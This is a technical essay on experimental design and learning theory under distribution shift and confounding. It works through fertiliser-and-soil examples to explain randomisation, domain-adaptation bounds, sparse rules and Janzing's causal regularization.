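Blocking reduces the noise. The experimenter divides the land into blocks of similar soil and randomly chooses which plots to fertilise within each block. Suppose one block contains the four rich plots, another contains the four poor plots, and two plots in each are fertilised. All 36 possible draws put two rich and two poor plots in each group, so the apparent gain from soil alone is always zero. Real blocks are never this uniform, so differences within each block still cause some error. The experimenter can form blocks without a soil map because neighbouring plots are usually similar.

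Random assignment also lets the experimenter calculate how far to trust the result. If the fertiliser does nothing, the unblocked lottery produces a gain of 2 tonnes only once in 70 draws, so such a gain would be fairly strong evidence of an effect. The experimenter can't make this calculation when someone has picked the layout by judgement.

Fisher set out these principles in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). Speed (1990), in an introduction to the paper, says it contains the first careful discussion of why randomisation makes the estimate of error valid, although Fisher could not yet cite an experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed this way. William Gosset, the statistician who published as "Student", objected that a well-planned regular layout could be more precise than a random one. Speed thinks Gosset was right that the gain in precision outweighed the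 theoretical flaw.

In *Statistical Elements of a Successful Farm-scale Trial*, Cao, Rakshit and colleagues (2026) simulated trials in which a farmer applies three rates of nitrogen in strips across a field. Randomising the strips did not improve precision, and regular layouts produced more accurate maps of where the crop responded. With regular layouts, however, as many as 23% of trials showed an effect when nitrogen had none. Modern harvesters record yield every few metres, and treating each record as an independent plot produced false effects in 32–40% of the trials, because all the records from one strip share the same treatment and much of the same soil.

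Speed's more general criticism of Fisher's approach is that randomisation and blocking deal with variation between plots in one trial, but yields often vary much more between places and years. A valid experiment on one farm therefore does not establish what the fertiliser will do on another.

### Farm records against trials

Henningsen, Low and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* that most empirical studies in agricultural economics use observational data, because many of the field's questions do not permit experiments. Nobody can assign import tariffs at random, for example. Researchers can run fertiliser trials, though, and compare the results with farm records.

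In Malawi, field trials and a household survey gave estimates of maize's response to nitrogen that differ by a factor of about two. Mkondiwa, Hurley and Pardey (2024), in *Closing the gaps in experimental and observational crop response estimates*, used more than 3,000 trials on farmers' fields from the 1995/96 and 1997/98 seasons, and a survey of about 10,000 households from 2010–11. They estimated how much maize one more kilogram of nitrogen adds for a farmer who already applies 55 kg per hectare. The estimate was 20.58 kg from the trials (95% interval 19.1 to 22.1) and 10.56 kg from the survey (9.8 to 11.4).

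These intervals are nowhere near overlapping. They cover only the uncertainty from sampling, which is not what separates the two estimates.

Soil is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If Malawian farmers favoured their best soil, as the Kenyan farmers did, the survey should have *overstated* the response. Either other differences evidently mattered more, or the Malawian farmers chose soil differently. The trials followed a standard protocol for weeding and pest control, mostly used hybrid seed, and took place on fields that had received no fertiliser for two years. The trials and the survey were also more than a decade apart, so the weather differed. The choice between survey and trial data has had consequences for policy. One evaluation of Malawi's fertiliser subsidy used survey responses and found it too costly, while another used trial responses and found that it paid off.

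Studies of crop rotation, growing different crops in turn on the same field, show how hard it can be to classify a variable. *Combining randomized field experiments with observational satellite data to assess the benefits* (2021) found that satellite data alone underestimated the benefit of rotation for corn yields in the Midwestern United States. It attributes this partly to fertiliser being an unmeasured confounder, since rotated fields tend to get less of it. *Precrop Payoffs* (2025) starts from the same pattern but treats fertiliser as a *mediator*, a variable through which rotation has some of its effect, because farmers apply less fertiliser as a result of rotating their crops.

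On the first view, an analyst should adjust for fertiliser. On the second, adjusting would change the question from what happens when farmers adopt rotation to what would happen if they adopted it and kept their fertiliser use fixed. An analyst cannot tell which view is right from yield and fertiliser records alone, because that depends on why farmers use less fertiliser.

*Precrop Payoffs* also reports a counterexample, in which leaving soil variables out of the American estimates made no substantial difference. Soil is a confounder only if it is related to both the farmer's choice and the yield. Here one of those links may have been weak, or the other recorded variables may have accounted for most of soil's influence. The researchers lacked the soil data to repeat the check for Canada, China and France.

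Where soil does matter, a study that records it can still mislead if the analysis discards it. Henningsen and colleagues warn about methods such as Lasso, which keeps only the variables that improve prediction. If fertiliser use closely follows soil quality, adding soil to a model that already includes fertiliser improves accuracy little, so Lasso may drop soil. The fertiliser coefficient then includes soil's contribution to yield.

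The clearest evidence on effect modification comes from trials with 336 farmers in 48 villages in western Kenya, reported in *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020). Each farmer had plots with and without a recommended package of inputs, so differences between farmers could not explain the measured gain. The researchers estimated how the gain varied with soil, management and other characteristics, and used the results to predict the gain on ordinary farms.

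For maize, the value of the extra crop was 3.9 times the cost of the package in the trials and 4.2 times on ordinary farms. For soybeans, it fell from 12.5 times the cost to 0.6, so the average farmer would lose money. The correction for soil raised the predicted gain for maize and lowered it for soybeans, so no fixed discount on trial results would have worked for both crops. Better management in the trials and the treatment of failed harvests also contributed to the drop for soybeans. The soil correction is less certain than these other adjustments, because the researchers had no soil samples from the farmers' other plots and relied on survey answers instead.

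### Can soil maps fill the gap?

Researchers who lack soil samples can use digital soil maps. Soil scientists make these maps by fitting a statistical model to data from sampled sites, then using it to predict soil properties elsewhere from climate, terrain and satellite images of vegetation. The model's most useful predictors are not necessarily causes of the soil's properties.

Zhang and Wadoux (2026), in *Can Digital Soil Mapping Be Causal?*, argue that digital soil mapping models seldom justify a causal reading. In their example from global data, warmer places have less soil carbon than cooler places with similar amounts of vegetation. Averaged across the vegetation groups, however, warmer places appear to have more.

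Zhang and Wadoux write that a causal reading needs an explicit causal graph, measurements of every common cause, and data whose patterns of independence match the graph. Soil maps usually meet these conditions only in part, because past land use and many underground processes go unrecorded. They suggest building known processes, such as the decomposition of plant matter, into the models. This would make the causal assumptions easier to inspect, but the description of a process can be wrong, and they acknowledge that scientists only partly understand many of these processes. They conclude that the main strength of soil maps is prediction.

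Even prediction can fail in a new place. In a September 2026 preprint, Adeniyi and colleagues attribute this partly to predictors that the soil itself affects. Map-makers may use vegetation greenness to predict soil properties, but greenness depends on how much water the soil supplies, and the plants in turn change the soil. The usual model is S = f(x) + e, where S is the soil property, x the predictors and e the error. If x also depends on S and on time t, the model becomes S = f(x(S, t)) + e, and a relationship learned in one place may not hold in another. For example, planting trees can change soil carbon in opposite directions on carbon-poor and carbon-rich grassland.

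Random cross-validation can miss this failure, just as it misses confounding in the farm survey. Standard checks on where a map is applicable can also miss it, because they flag unfamiliar predictor values but not familiar values that now occur with different soil.

Adeniyi and colleagues say that the resulting error would remain even with perfect data and any algorithm. This claim seems too strong, since their own remedies include models that vary by place and time and use repeated satellite images to track vegetation changes. Their paper synthesises earlier work and presents no new data. They propose testing whether the errors of an existing soil-carbon map are largest where vegetation, soil and water affect one another most strongly.

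## When does a VC bound still hold after the data distribution changes?

A VC bound limits a rule's error on the distribution that supplied its training examples. To limit the error on a different distribution, one must also assume or measure something about how the two distributions are related. The standard result of this kind is in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009). It addresses *domain adaptation*, in which a learner has labeled examples from an old setting but few or no labels from a new one. Typically, this might be a spam filter that learned from some users' email and now has to work for someone else.

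### The domain-adaptation bound

For every rule h in the hypothesis class,

new error of h ≤ old error of h + ½ · discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy measures how the inputs differ between the two settings, without using the labels. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The discrepancy is twice the largest difference between these shares across all pairs of rules. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of old and new error that a single rule in the class achieves.

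To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree, so the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus their new rate of disagreement. That rate exceeds the old rate of disagreement by at most half the discrepancy. The old rate is at most the sum of their old errors, because two rules can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since the old and new errors of h* sum to λ.

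VC dimension helps bound the first two terms. It limits the gap between training error and error in the old setting, and it limits the error in estimating the discrepancy from unlabeled inputs. With m′ inputs from each setting, Ben-David and colleagues add 4·√((2d·ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ))/m′) to cover that estimation error, where d is the VC dimension. For the four functions of the farm example, with 10,000 plots from each setting and 95% confidence, this is 0.26. With a million plots from each it falls to 0.03, but adding unlabeled inputs does not reduce λ.

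### From farm records to coin tosses

In this example, the old setting is the farm survey and the new one is the agency's trial, where a coin toss decides which plots get fertiliser. In each setting, half the plots have fertiliser. Any two of the four functions therefore disagree equally often in both settings, so the discrepancy is zero. The best joint rule is "fertiliser means high yield" in both cases, so λ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 in the direct case and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 in the confounded case.

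| | Direct case | Confounded case |
|---|---|---|
| Old error | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half the discrepancy | 0 | 0 |
| Joint error λ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bound on the new error | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| True new error | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The bound holds in both cases but is useless in practice, since random guessing would be wrong only half the time. The bound is 0.4 too high because the learned rule is also the best joint rule, so the bound includes the rule's error on the old distribution twice, in addition to its error on the new one.

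The difference between the two columns comes entirely from λ. The agency can calculate the first two rows from the survey and a list of the plots that the coin selected, but it needs the yields on those plots to calculate λ. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this problem and remark that anyone with enough labeled data from the new setting to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt an old rule. The 113 coin-toss plots that can distinguish the direct case from the confounded one would also distinguish the two values of λ, but by then the agency would have measured the new error directly.

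In their experiments on Amazon reviews of books, kitchenware and other products, they treat λ as small enough to ignore. A single rule that gives positive weight to positive words and negative weight to negative words probably works for every kind of product. This is a good reason to ignore λ, but it rests on knowledge of how people write reviews. The agency would need a comparable reason to think that fertilised plots will still do better when a coin toss decides which plots get fertiliser, and to have one it would already have to believe that fertiliser works.

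A simpler bound in the same paper replaces λ with the average difference between the old and new chances of a high yield, given the input. These chances stay the same in the direct case, but in the confounded case they move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, a difference of 0.3 for both kinds of plot. The bound is then 0.2 in the direct case and 0.5 in the confounded case, which are the true errors. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) develops a bound of this form, partly because λ is usually intractable to compute and often makes the original bound very loose. On the farm, though, the 0.3 is as hard to get as λ, because both depend on yields that nobody has seen yet.

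### Covariate shift and a changed relation

Many domain adaptation methods assume *covariate shift*, where the distribution of the inputs changes but the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. In the confounded case, the coin toss instead changes the probability of a high yield, given whether a plot is fertilised, but keeps the share of fertilised plots the same.

If the survey had also recorded soil, the same coin toss would be a covariate shift. In the confounded case, the chance of a high yield depends only on soil, and the coin changes only how often each combination of soil and fertiliser occurs. For example, fertilised plots with poor soil go from 5% of the land to 25%. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends partly on what the researcher measured.

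Recording soil also lets the agency detect part of the risk without measuring any new yields. "Fertiliser means high yield" and "rich soil means high yield" disagree on 10% of the surveyed plots and on 50% of the coin-toss plots, so half the discrepancy is now 0.4. The soil rule errs 12.5% of the time in both settings, so λ is 0.25. For the fertiliser rule, the bound is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.85, hardly better than the earlier 0.9. But the agency can now estimate 0.4 of that from a list of plots, and a discrepancy that large would be a reason not to rely on the survey.

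### What no adaptation method can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that a method with no labels from the new setting cannot, in general, do without a small λ or a small discrepancy, even if covariate shift holds and the method studies the new inputs before choosing a rule.

Their first example uses thresholds on a line. The old inputs are the odd-numbered marks on a ruler, all labeled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered marks, all labeled 1. If the marks are close together, every stretch of the ruler contains almost the same share of the odd marks as of the even ones, so the discrepancy is close to zero. Covariate shift holds because no mark appears in both sets, so none changes its label. A learner that has seen only zeros will predict 0 on the new marks and be wrong every time. A threshold can fit either set perfectly,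 but none does well on both, so λ is close to 1.

The general proof is a two-point argument, like the one about estimating the effect of fertiliser. The even marks might all have label 1 or all have label 0, and the learner receives the same data either way. Whatever rule it chooses, its errors in the two situations add up to 1, so in one of them its error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

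A small λ is not enough on its own either. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The new inputs all lie above 0.9. Among rules of the form "1 below the threshold, otherwise 0", the best for the old data puts the threshold at 0.7, so it predicts 0 for every new input. A common remedy reweights the old examples to resemble the new inputs, which here means learning only from the examples above 0.9 and predicting 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the new labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0. λ is small in both cases, at 0.2 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The proof makes covariate shift hold in both by interleaving old and new points above 0.9, like the marks on the ruler.

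The difficulty in these contrived-looking constructions also arises in practice when there are many possible inputs. Two photographs are almost never identical, so the data can hardly ever contradict the assumption that identical photographs would get the same label, and the assumption helps the learner little. It helps much more in the farm example, because with soil recorded there are only four kinds of plot, and farmers who sometimes fertilise poor land produce all four. A large enough survey would show the most likely yield for each kind, and under covariate shift those answers would still be right after the coin toss.

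Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that this dependence on the number of possible inputs is unavoidable. The total number of examples required grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related and with a rule in a small class that fits the new distribution perfectly. In some cases, however, most of those examples can be unlabeled inputs from the new distribution, and the number of labeled examples required then depends on VC dimension in the usual way.

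### Allowing a rule to abstain

Another way around the impossibility results is to let the learner decline to answer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the classifier abstain on some inputs. For any class of finite VC dimension, they guarantee that it makes few errors on arbitrary new inputs, even ones an adversary picks. They also require it to answer on nearly all inputs from the old distribution, so that it can't simply abstain every time. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) instead let the learner reject the whole new data set, provided it almost never does so when the old and new inputs have the same distribution.

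Abstention can help when soil and fertiliser are perfectly matched in the data. Suppose a survey records both for every plot on a farm, where all the rich plots were fertilised and had high yields, and all the poor plots were unfertilised and had low yields. A rule that predicts yield from fertiliser and a rule that predicts it from soil both fit this survey without error. If a coin toss then decides which plots are fertilised, about half will be fertilised poor plots or unfertilised rich ones, which the survey never contained. The two rules disagree on these plots, so a cautious learner abstains on them and predicts yields only for the rest.

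One of the tests that the 2023 paper uses would detect the change. It compares averages of the features, and of products of features, in the two settings. If 1 stands for fertiliser and for rich soil, and 0 for their absence, both averages are 0.5 before and after the coin toss. The average of their product falls from 0.5 to 0.25. (The paper's guarantees for this test require old inputs with a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, which these are not.)

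Abstention does not help if nobody recorded soil. The only input is then fertiliser, and its distribution is the same in both settings, so a learner that satisfies the conditions above must accept the new data set or answer on nearly every plot in it. Its guarantee assumes that one labeling rule holds in both settings, which is false in the confounded case. The 2023 paper also gives a guarantee without this assumption, but it allows the error to be as large as a multiple of λ. The paper proves that no learner of this kind can improve on λ by more than a constant factor.

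Even where a single labeling rule holds, the computation may be too slow. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show that an efficient method for rejecting whole data sets can be turned into an efficient method for rejecting single inputs. Known obstacles to rejecting single inputs therefore also apply to rejecting whole data sets, even for flat boundaries in many dimensions. Klivans and colleagues avoid these obstacles for flat boundaries by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses.

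### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues limit which changes in the data distribution matter for a rule. In their example, photographs of cats and dogs have a red top-left pixel in training and a yellow one afterward. The rule "cat XOR pixel" gives the same answers as the rule "cat" when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow. The two rules therefore agree on every training photograph and disagree on every later one, so half the discrepancy between the two distributions is 1. This makes the domain-adaptation bound vacuous for both rules, even though "cat" is always right.

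Their measure of overlap between two distributions is the *weight ratio* ρ. For a tolerance ε, it is

ρ(ε) = the smallest value of (old probability of S) / (new probability of S),

taken over all events S whose new probability is at least ε. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if something with a new probability of at least ε never happened in the old setting. A rule whose new error is at least ε must have had an old error of at least ρ·ε, and a large enough sample will expose an error of that size. The classic VC bound therefore carries over to the new distribution with ρ·ε in place of ε. If clay plots make up 5% of the survey and 50% of a new region, for instance, and nothing else differs, ρ is 0.1 and the learner needs roughly ten times as many examples. For the photographs, the event "the pixel is yellow" makes ρ zero.

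The main theorem applies this comparison only to the features that the rules use. Let f be the true rule and suppose that it uses at most k of the n recorded features, which is what Aaronson and colleagues mean by a *sparse* rule. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available once the k features have been chosen. With

m ≥ C · ((d + k·log n) / ε) · log(1/(δε))

training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every k-feature rule h that fits all of them has an error of at most ε on *every* new distribution that matches the old one on the features used by h or f. The match has to be joint, so the features must occur in the same combinations equally often. All other features may change in any way at all.

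The first part of the proof counts the ways to choose the features, of which there are at most nᵏ. Combining M classes of VC dimension d gives a class of VC dimension at most 4d + 10·ln M. For straight-line rules on two features out of 1,000, this limit is about 143. With a million features it is about 281, whereas linear rules that can use all the features would have a VC dimension of 1,000,001. The classic bound then limits the old error of h to ε.

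Whether h and f disagree about an example depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in both settings, h and f disagree with the same probability, so the error does not change.

The bound can fail even if the distributions match on the features that f uses. The true rule for the photographs uses only the animal, and the proportions of cats and dogs may stay the same, but "cat XOR pixel" is always wrong once the pixel turns yellow. Which changes are safe therefore depends on which of the rules that fit the training data is used.

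If the match is only approximate, with a weight ratio of at least r on the relevant features, the theorem still holds with r·ε in place of ε in the sample size. For noisy labels the guarantee becomes

new error ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

where opt is the lowest old error in the class. On the original farm, with soil unrecorded, r is 1 and opt is 0.2, which gives 0.6 and 0.9 again, plus ε.

### Grue

Aaronson and colleagues present their theory as an answer to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is also evidence that all emeralds are grue, which implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

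The date is like the pixel in that it has had only one value so far. "Green" depends on colour alone, while "grue" depends on colour and date, so a preference for sparse rules selects "green". Goodman replied that this depends on the vocabulary. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date and green after), "green" is the more complicated word because its definition includes a date. Aaronson and colleagues respond that we experience the world through distinguished features, such as visual and auditory channels, so the choice of vocabulary is not arbitrary.

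This is plausible for colour and time but less plausible for the columns of a data set. Suppose a survey records whether each plot was fertilised and whether its treatment "suits" its soil, meaning that the plot is rich and fertilised or poor and unfertilised. Soil type can be worked out from these two columns, but a rule based on soil now uses two features, while the fertiliser rule uses only one.

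To make its theorem depend less on the choice of columns, the paper extends it to rules that use a few weighted sums of the features. This requires more data, because the VC dimension can then grow in proportion to n instead of log n. It also weakens the preference against grue-like rules. If two features each take the value 0 or 1, "exactly one of them is 1" depends on a single sum, so "cat XOR pixel" can count as being as simple as "cat". The guarantee still holds, because the two settings must still match on every sum that either rule uses.

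### Evidence from California and Texas

An experiment in the paper uses American census data from 2024. Aaronson and colleagues trained models on 81,451 people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on 58,797 people in Texas. The models could use up to 711 columns, and a penalty on the weights controlled how many they did use. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for high and low earners:

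| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy on held-out Californians showed almost no sign of the problem, while accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points between the second row and the last. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. But sparsity may not be the whole explanation. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% to 77.3% as the number of columns rose from 672 to 702, which is a large drop for 30 extra columns. The penalty also keeps the weights small, and larger weights could have caused some of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association, because they compared the columns one at a time and did not know which ones the true rule uses.

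### Fertiliser and soil as two features

On the perfectly matched farm, the true rule uses soil, but a learner may well return the fertiliser rule, which fits the survey equally well. The theorem then requires the joint distribution of fertiliser and soil to stay the same. The distribution of each feature on its own doesn't change, since half the plots are rich and half have fertiliser both before and after the coin toss. But mismatched plots increase from none of the land to half. For any tolerance up to 50%, ρ is therefore 0/0.5 = 0, and the guarantee no longer holds. The fertiliser rule's error rate rises from zero on the survey to 50% after the coin toss.

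If the learner had returned the soil rule, the guarantee would have held, because only soil would be relevant and its distribution has not changed. Sparsity cannot help the learner choose between the soil and fertiliser rules, since each uses one feature. The user cannot check whether the condition holds either, because the survey could be exactly the same if fertiliser were the true cause and soil had no effect. In that case, the fertiliser rule would keep its guarantee after the coin toss. The theorem gives different results for the direct and confounded cases, but only someone who knows which features the true rule uses can tell which case applies.

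The learner does better if farmers are less consistent. If they fertilise 90% of rich plots and 10% of poor ones, mismatched plots make up a tenth of the survey and half of the trial, so ρ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The learner then needs about five times as many examples as it would without the shift, and those examples eliminate the fertiliser rule. With noiseless yields, the chance that this rule fits 50 surveyed plots without an error is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If farmers fertilise 99% of rich plots and 1% of poor ones, ρ is 0.02 and the chance is about 60%.

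If the yields are noisy, as in the original example, and soil is recorded, a learner with a large survey chooses the soil rule, because its error of 12.5% is lower than the fertiliser rule's 20%. Only soil is then relevant, so r is 1 and the guarantee is 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375, plus ε. The domain-adaptation bound for the same rule is higher, at 0.775, because it includes a discrepancy between soil and fertiliser that does not affect this rule.

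Sparsity therefore protects a rule against changes in the features that neither it nor the true rule uses, and the number of extra examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of those features. It does not protect a rule that relies on a proxy for the cause, and preferring sparse rules can even lead a learner to choose the proxy. Suppose yields are high only where the soil is both deep and well drained, and farmers fertilise exactly those plots. The true rule uses two features and the fertiliser rule uses one, so a learner that chooses the sparsest rule consistent with the survey will choose the fertiliser rule.

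## Can limiting a model's capacity reduce the error caused by confounding?

Limiting a model's capacity can reduce the error caused by confounding if the confounding comes from many hidden causes whose effects on the outcome are unrelated to one another. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) proves this for one model of confounding, in which a capacity measure limits how far the interventional error can exceed the observational error. The result is compatible with the two-point argument because it relies on an assumption about how hidden causes act that the survey data alone cannot supply.

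### Hidden causes that act like a small sample

In Janzing's model, a regression rule predicts a numerical outcome, such as tonnes of maize per hectare, from d inputs, such as the amounts of d nutrients. A list of coefficients, a, gives the true effects of the inputs. There are also ℓ independent hidden sources, each of which may affect both the inputs and the outcome. The sources' weights on the outcome are drawn at random, without regard to how the sources affect the inputs.

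Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. In this model it returns the true coefficients, *a*, plus an error from confounding, even with unlimited data. Suppose there is one input with variance 1, and the hidden sources together contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome. To get the error in the coefficient, we multiply each source's weight on the input by its weight on the outcome and add up the products. The error is typically about 1/√100 = 0.1 with 100 sources, because the products mostly cancel, but it is either 1 or −1 with a single source.

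Overfitting produces errors in the same way. In a small sample without confounding, the noise in the outcome correlates with the inputs by chance, and this error shrinks like 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Janzing shows that the correspondence is exact if the random draws in the two problems have matching distributions, with ℓ in place of n. A regression on unlimited data with 30 hidden sources then errs just as a regression on 30 unconfounded examples would.

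### Penalties that stay with unlimited data

Ridge regression and lasso are standard protections against overfitting. Both minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared coefficients in ridge and λ times the sum of their absolute values in lasso. A larger λ penalises large coefficients more heavily, which limits the model's effective capacity. Analysts who only want predictions can let λ shrink towards zero as the sample grows, because chance correlations fade. Janzing keeps the penalty even with unlimited data, because more data does not remove confounding.

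For example, suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variance 1 and true coefficients (1, 0), and confounding adds (0, 1). Least squares returns (1, 1), whose squared distance from the truth is 1. Ridge with λ = 1 halves both coefficients to (0.5, 0.5), which reduces the squared distance to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Setting both coefficients to zero would raise it back to 1. The penalty halves the error, but the two coefficients are still equal, so we can't tell from them which input matters.

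Ridge can do better when the inputs vary more along some principal components than others. Principal components are weighted combinations of the inputs that are uncorrelated with one another. Ridge multiplies the coefficient of a component with variance s² by s²/(s² + λ). In the version of Janzing's model with normally distributed weights, the true effects have about the same size along every component, but the confounding error is proportional to 1/s, so it is ten times larger where the variance is 0.01 than where it is 1. With λ = 1, ridge keeps half of the coefficient where the variance is 1 but only about 1% where the variance is 0.01 and the confounding error is larger.

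### Estimating the strength of confounding

Cross-validation is the usual way to choose λ, but with unlimited data it would choose zero, because the confounded pattern improves predictions on held-out data from the same source. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the regression coefficients. The strength ζ is

ζ = ‖confounding error‖² / (‖confounding error‖² + ‖a‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a list. It is 0 without confounding, 1 if the inputs have no effect at all, and 0.5 in the example with two inputs.

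Confounding inflates the coefficients in low-variance directions, so unusually large coefficients there suggest a high ζ. With many inputs, the squared length of the true coefficient vector is roughly (1 − ζ) times that of the regression coefficient vector. Janzing's method raises the penalty λ until the penalised coefficient vector has this squared length.

In *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (2022), Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues examine when this estimate works. If every direction has the same variance, the coefficients carry no information about ζ because there is no low-variance direction to inspect. Even with unequal variances, the estimator Janzing uses generally does not converge to the right value when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. Rendsburg and colleagues derive a corrected version that does, but it still assumes that the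 true effects and the hidden sources' weights are drawn independently at random, with no preferred direction. This assumption makes it possible to estimate the single number ζ, but not the individual effects.

The method also depends on the choice of units. Measuring a nutrient in grams instead of kilograms changes its variance, and therefore which directions count as low-variance. Rescaling every input to variance 1 removes this dependence but can destroy information the method uses, and Janzing has no general rule for when to rescale.

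### Simulations, a webcam and wine

Janzing simulated confounded data with 30 inputs, 30 hidden sources and 1,000 examples, and scored each run by a relative squared error. This error is defined like ζ, but uses the error of the fitted coefficients instead of the confounding error. Setting every coefficient to zero gives a score of 0.5. A run counted as a success if its score was at least 0.05 below both 0.5 and the least-squares score, and as a failure if it was at least 0.05 above either.

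| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Janzing's method, ridge | 69% | 8% |
| Janzing's method, lasso | 55% | 13% |
| Cross-validation, ridge | 8% | 56% |
| Cross-validation, lasso | 15% | 54% |

In a comparison with no confounding and only 50 examples, all four methods succeeded in 61–72% of runs. Cross-validation is therefore not weak in general, but it fails on the confounded data because it chooses too small a penalty. However, the confounded data favoured Janzing's method because they were simulated with the kind of confounding it assumes.

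Real data with known causal effects are scarce, so one test used an optical device. A laptop screen showed a webcam image of 3 × 3 pixels, and a light sensor in front of the screen measured its brightness. A random voltage controlled two small lamps, one shining on the webcam and the other on the sensor, so it was a common cause of the image and the measurement. The experimenters used the recorded voltage to calculate the correct coefficients, but hid the voltage from the method. Out of 12 data sets, three left no room for improvement. The method clearly improved on cross-validation in three of the other nine and did worse in none.

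The other test predicted people's ratings of red wine from 11 measured properties. Janzing assumed that the full set was unconfounded, then created confounding by leaving out alcohol content, the strongest predictor. Cross-validation gave a relative error of about 0.8, which Janzing's method reduced to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso. The ridge result is only slightly better than the error of 0.5 you get by assuming that none of the remaining properties affects taste. Both tests had a single confounder, which Janzing says "heavily violates our model assumptions", so the theory does not explain why the method did fairly well.

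### A bound on interventional error

Janzing also proves a bound that covers non-linear rules. It assumes ℓ uncorrelated hidden sources, each with variance 1, which may affect the inputs in any way. Their contribution to the outcome is a weighted sum with variance V, and the vector of weights is equally likely to point in any direction. The interventional error is the average squared error when someone sets the inputs from outside, using each combination of values as often as it occurs in the passive data.

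Each rule has a list of ℓ covariances, one between its predictions and each hidden source. Confounding makes a rule look better than it is when this list lines up with the sources' weights on the outcome. If ℓ is large, a randomly chosen list of weights is almost at right angles to any list fixed in advance, so the problem is small for a rule chosen before seeing the data. But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the data and will favour rules whose lists line up with the weights. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every rule in the class at once, as in ordinary capacity bounds.

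The *correlation dimension*, d_corr, is the dimension of the space spanned by these covariance lists for all the rules in the class. For linear rules on d inputs, every list is a weighted sum of the d lists for the individual inputs, so d_corr is at most d, however many hidden sources there are.

The bound for every rule in the class is

interventional error ≤ observational error + b · √( V · β · (d_corr + 1) / ℓ ).

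Let g(x) be the average outcome at inputs x after subtracting the hidden sources' contribution. The number b is an upper limit on the root-mean-square difference between a rule's predictions and g. The "+ 1" in the formula allows for g itself. The user chooses a value of β greater than 1, and a larger β gives more confidence but a wider margin.

The preprint gives e^(n(1 − β + ln β)/2) as the probability that the bound holds. Its appendix shows that this expression is an upper limit on the probability that the bound fails, and the published version correctly gives the probability of success as one minus this expression. Here n is the dimension of a space used in the proof, which is at most d_corr + 1, not the number of examples. With n = 4 and β = 5, the probability of failure is at most about 0.8%.

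The printed margin is also too small by a factor of 2 in both versions. The proof leaves out the coefficient of 2 on the cross terms when expanding the squared error, so the margin should be 2b·√(Vβ(d_corr + 1)/ℓ). For linear rules on three inputs, with b = V = 1 and β = 5, the corrected margin is 0.28 for 1,000 hidden sources and 0.89 for 100. Even without the theorem, the gap between the two errors cannot exceed 2b√V, which is 2 in this example. The theorem improves on that limit only if ℓ is greater than β(d_corr + 1), or more than 20 sources here.

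A small VC dimension does not guarantee a small correlation dimension. Suppose there are 100 independent sources with the same distribution, and the only input is a number from 1 to 100 that identifies the source with the highest value. Thresholds on this number have VC dimension 1, but their correlation dimension is 99. The ratio (d_corr + 1)/ℓ is then (99 + 1)/100 = 1, and the theorem gives no useful limit. Unlike VC dimension, correlation dimension depends on how the inputs are related to hidden variables.

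### One soil variable

The confounded farm has one hidden source, soil, so ℓ = 1. If a high yield counts as 1 and a low yield as 0, the squared error of each of the four functions equals its error rate. Rich soil raises the chance of a high yield from 0.5 to 0.875 and poor soil lowers it to 0.125, so √V is 0.375. The average outcome without the soil's contribution is 0.5, and every prediction is 0 or 1, so b is 0.5. Fertiliser is correlated with soil, so d_corr is 1.

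The trivial limit on the gap is 2 × 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.375. The actual gap for "fertiliser means high yield" is 0.3, since the coin toss raises its error from 20% to 50%. (Janzing's formula for the gap omits a factor of 2, so it would give 0.15.) The theorem multiplies the trivial limit by √(2β), which is always more than 1.41, so its margin exceeds 0.53 and is looser than the trivial limit itself.

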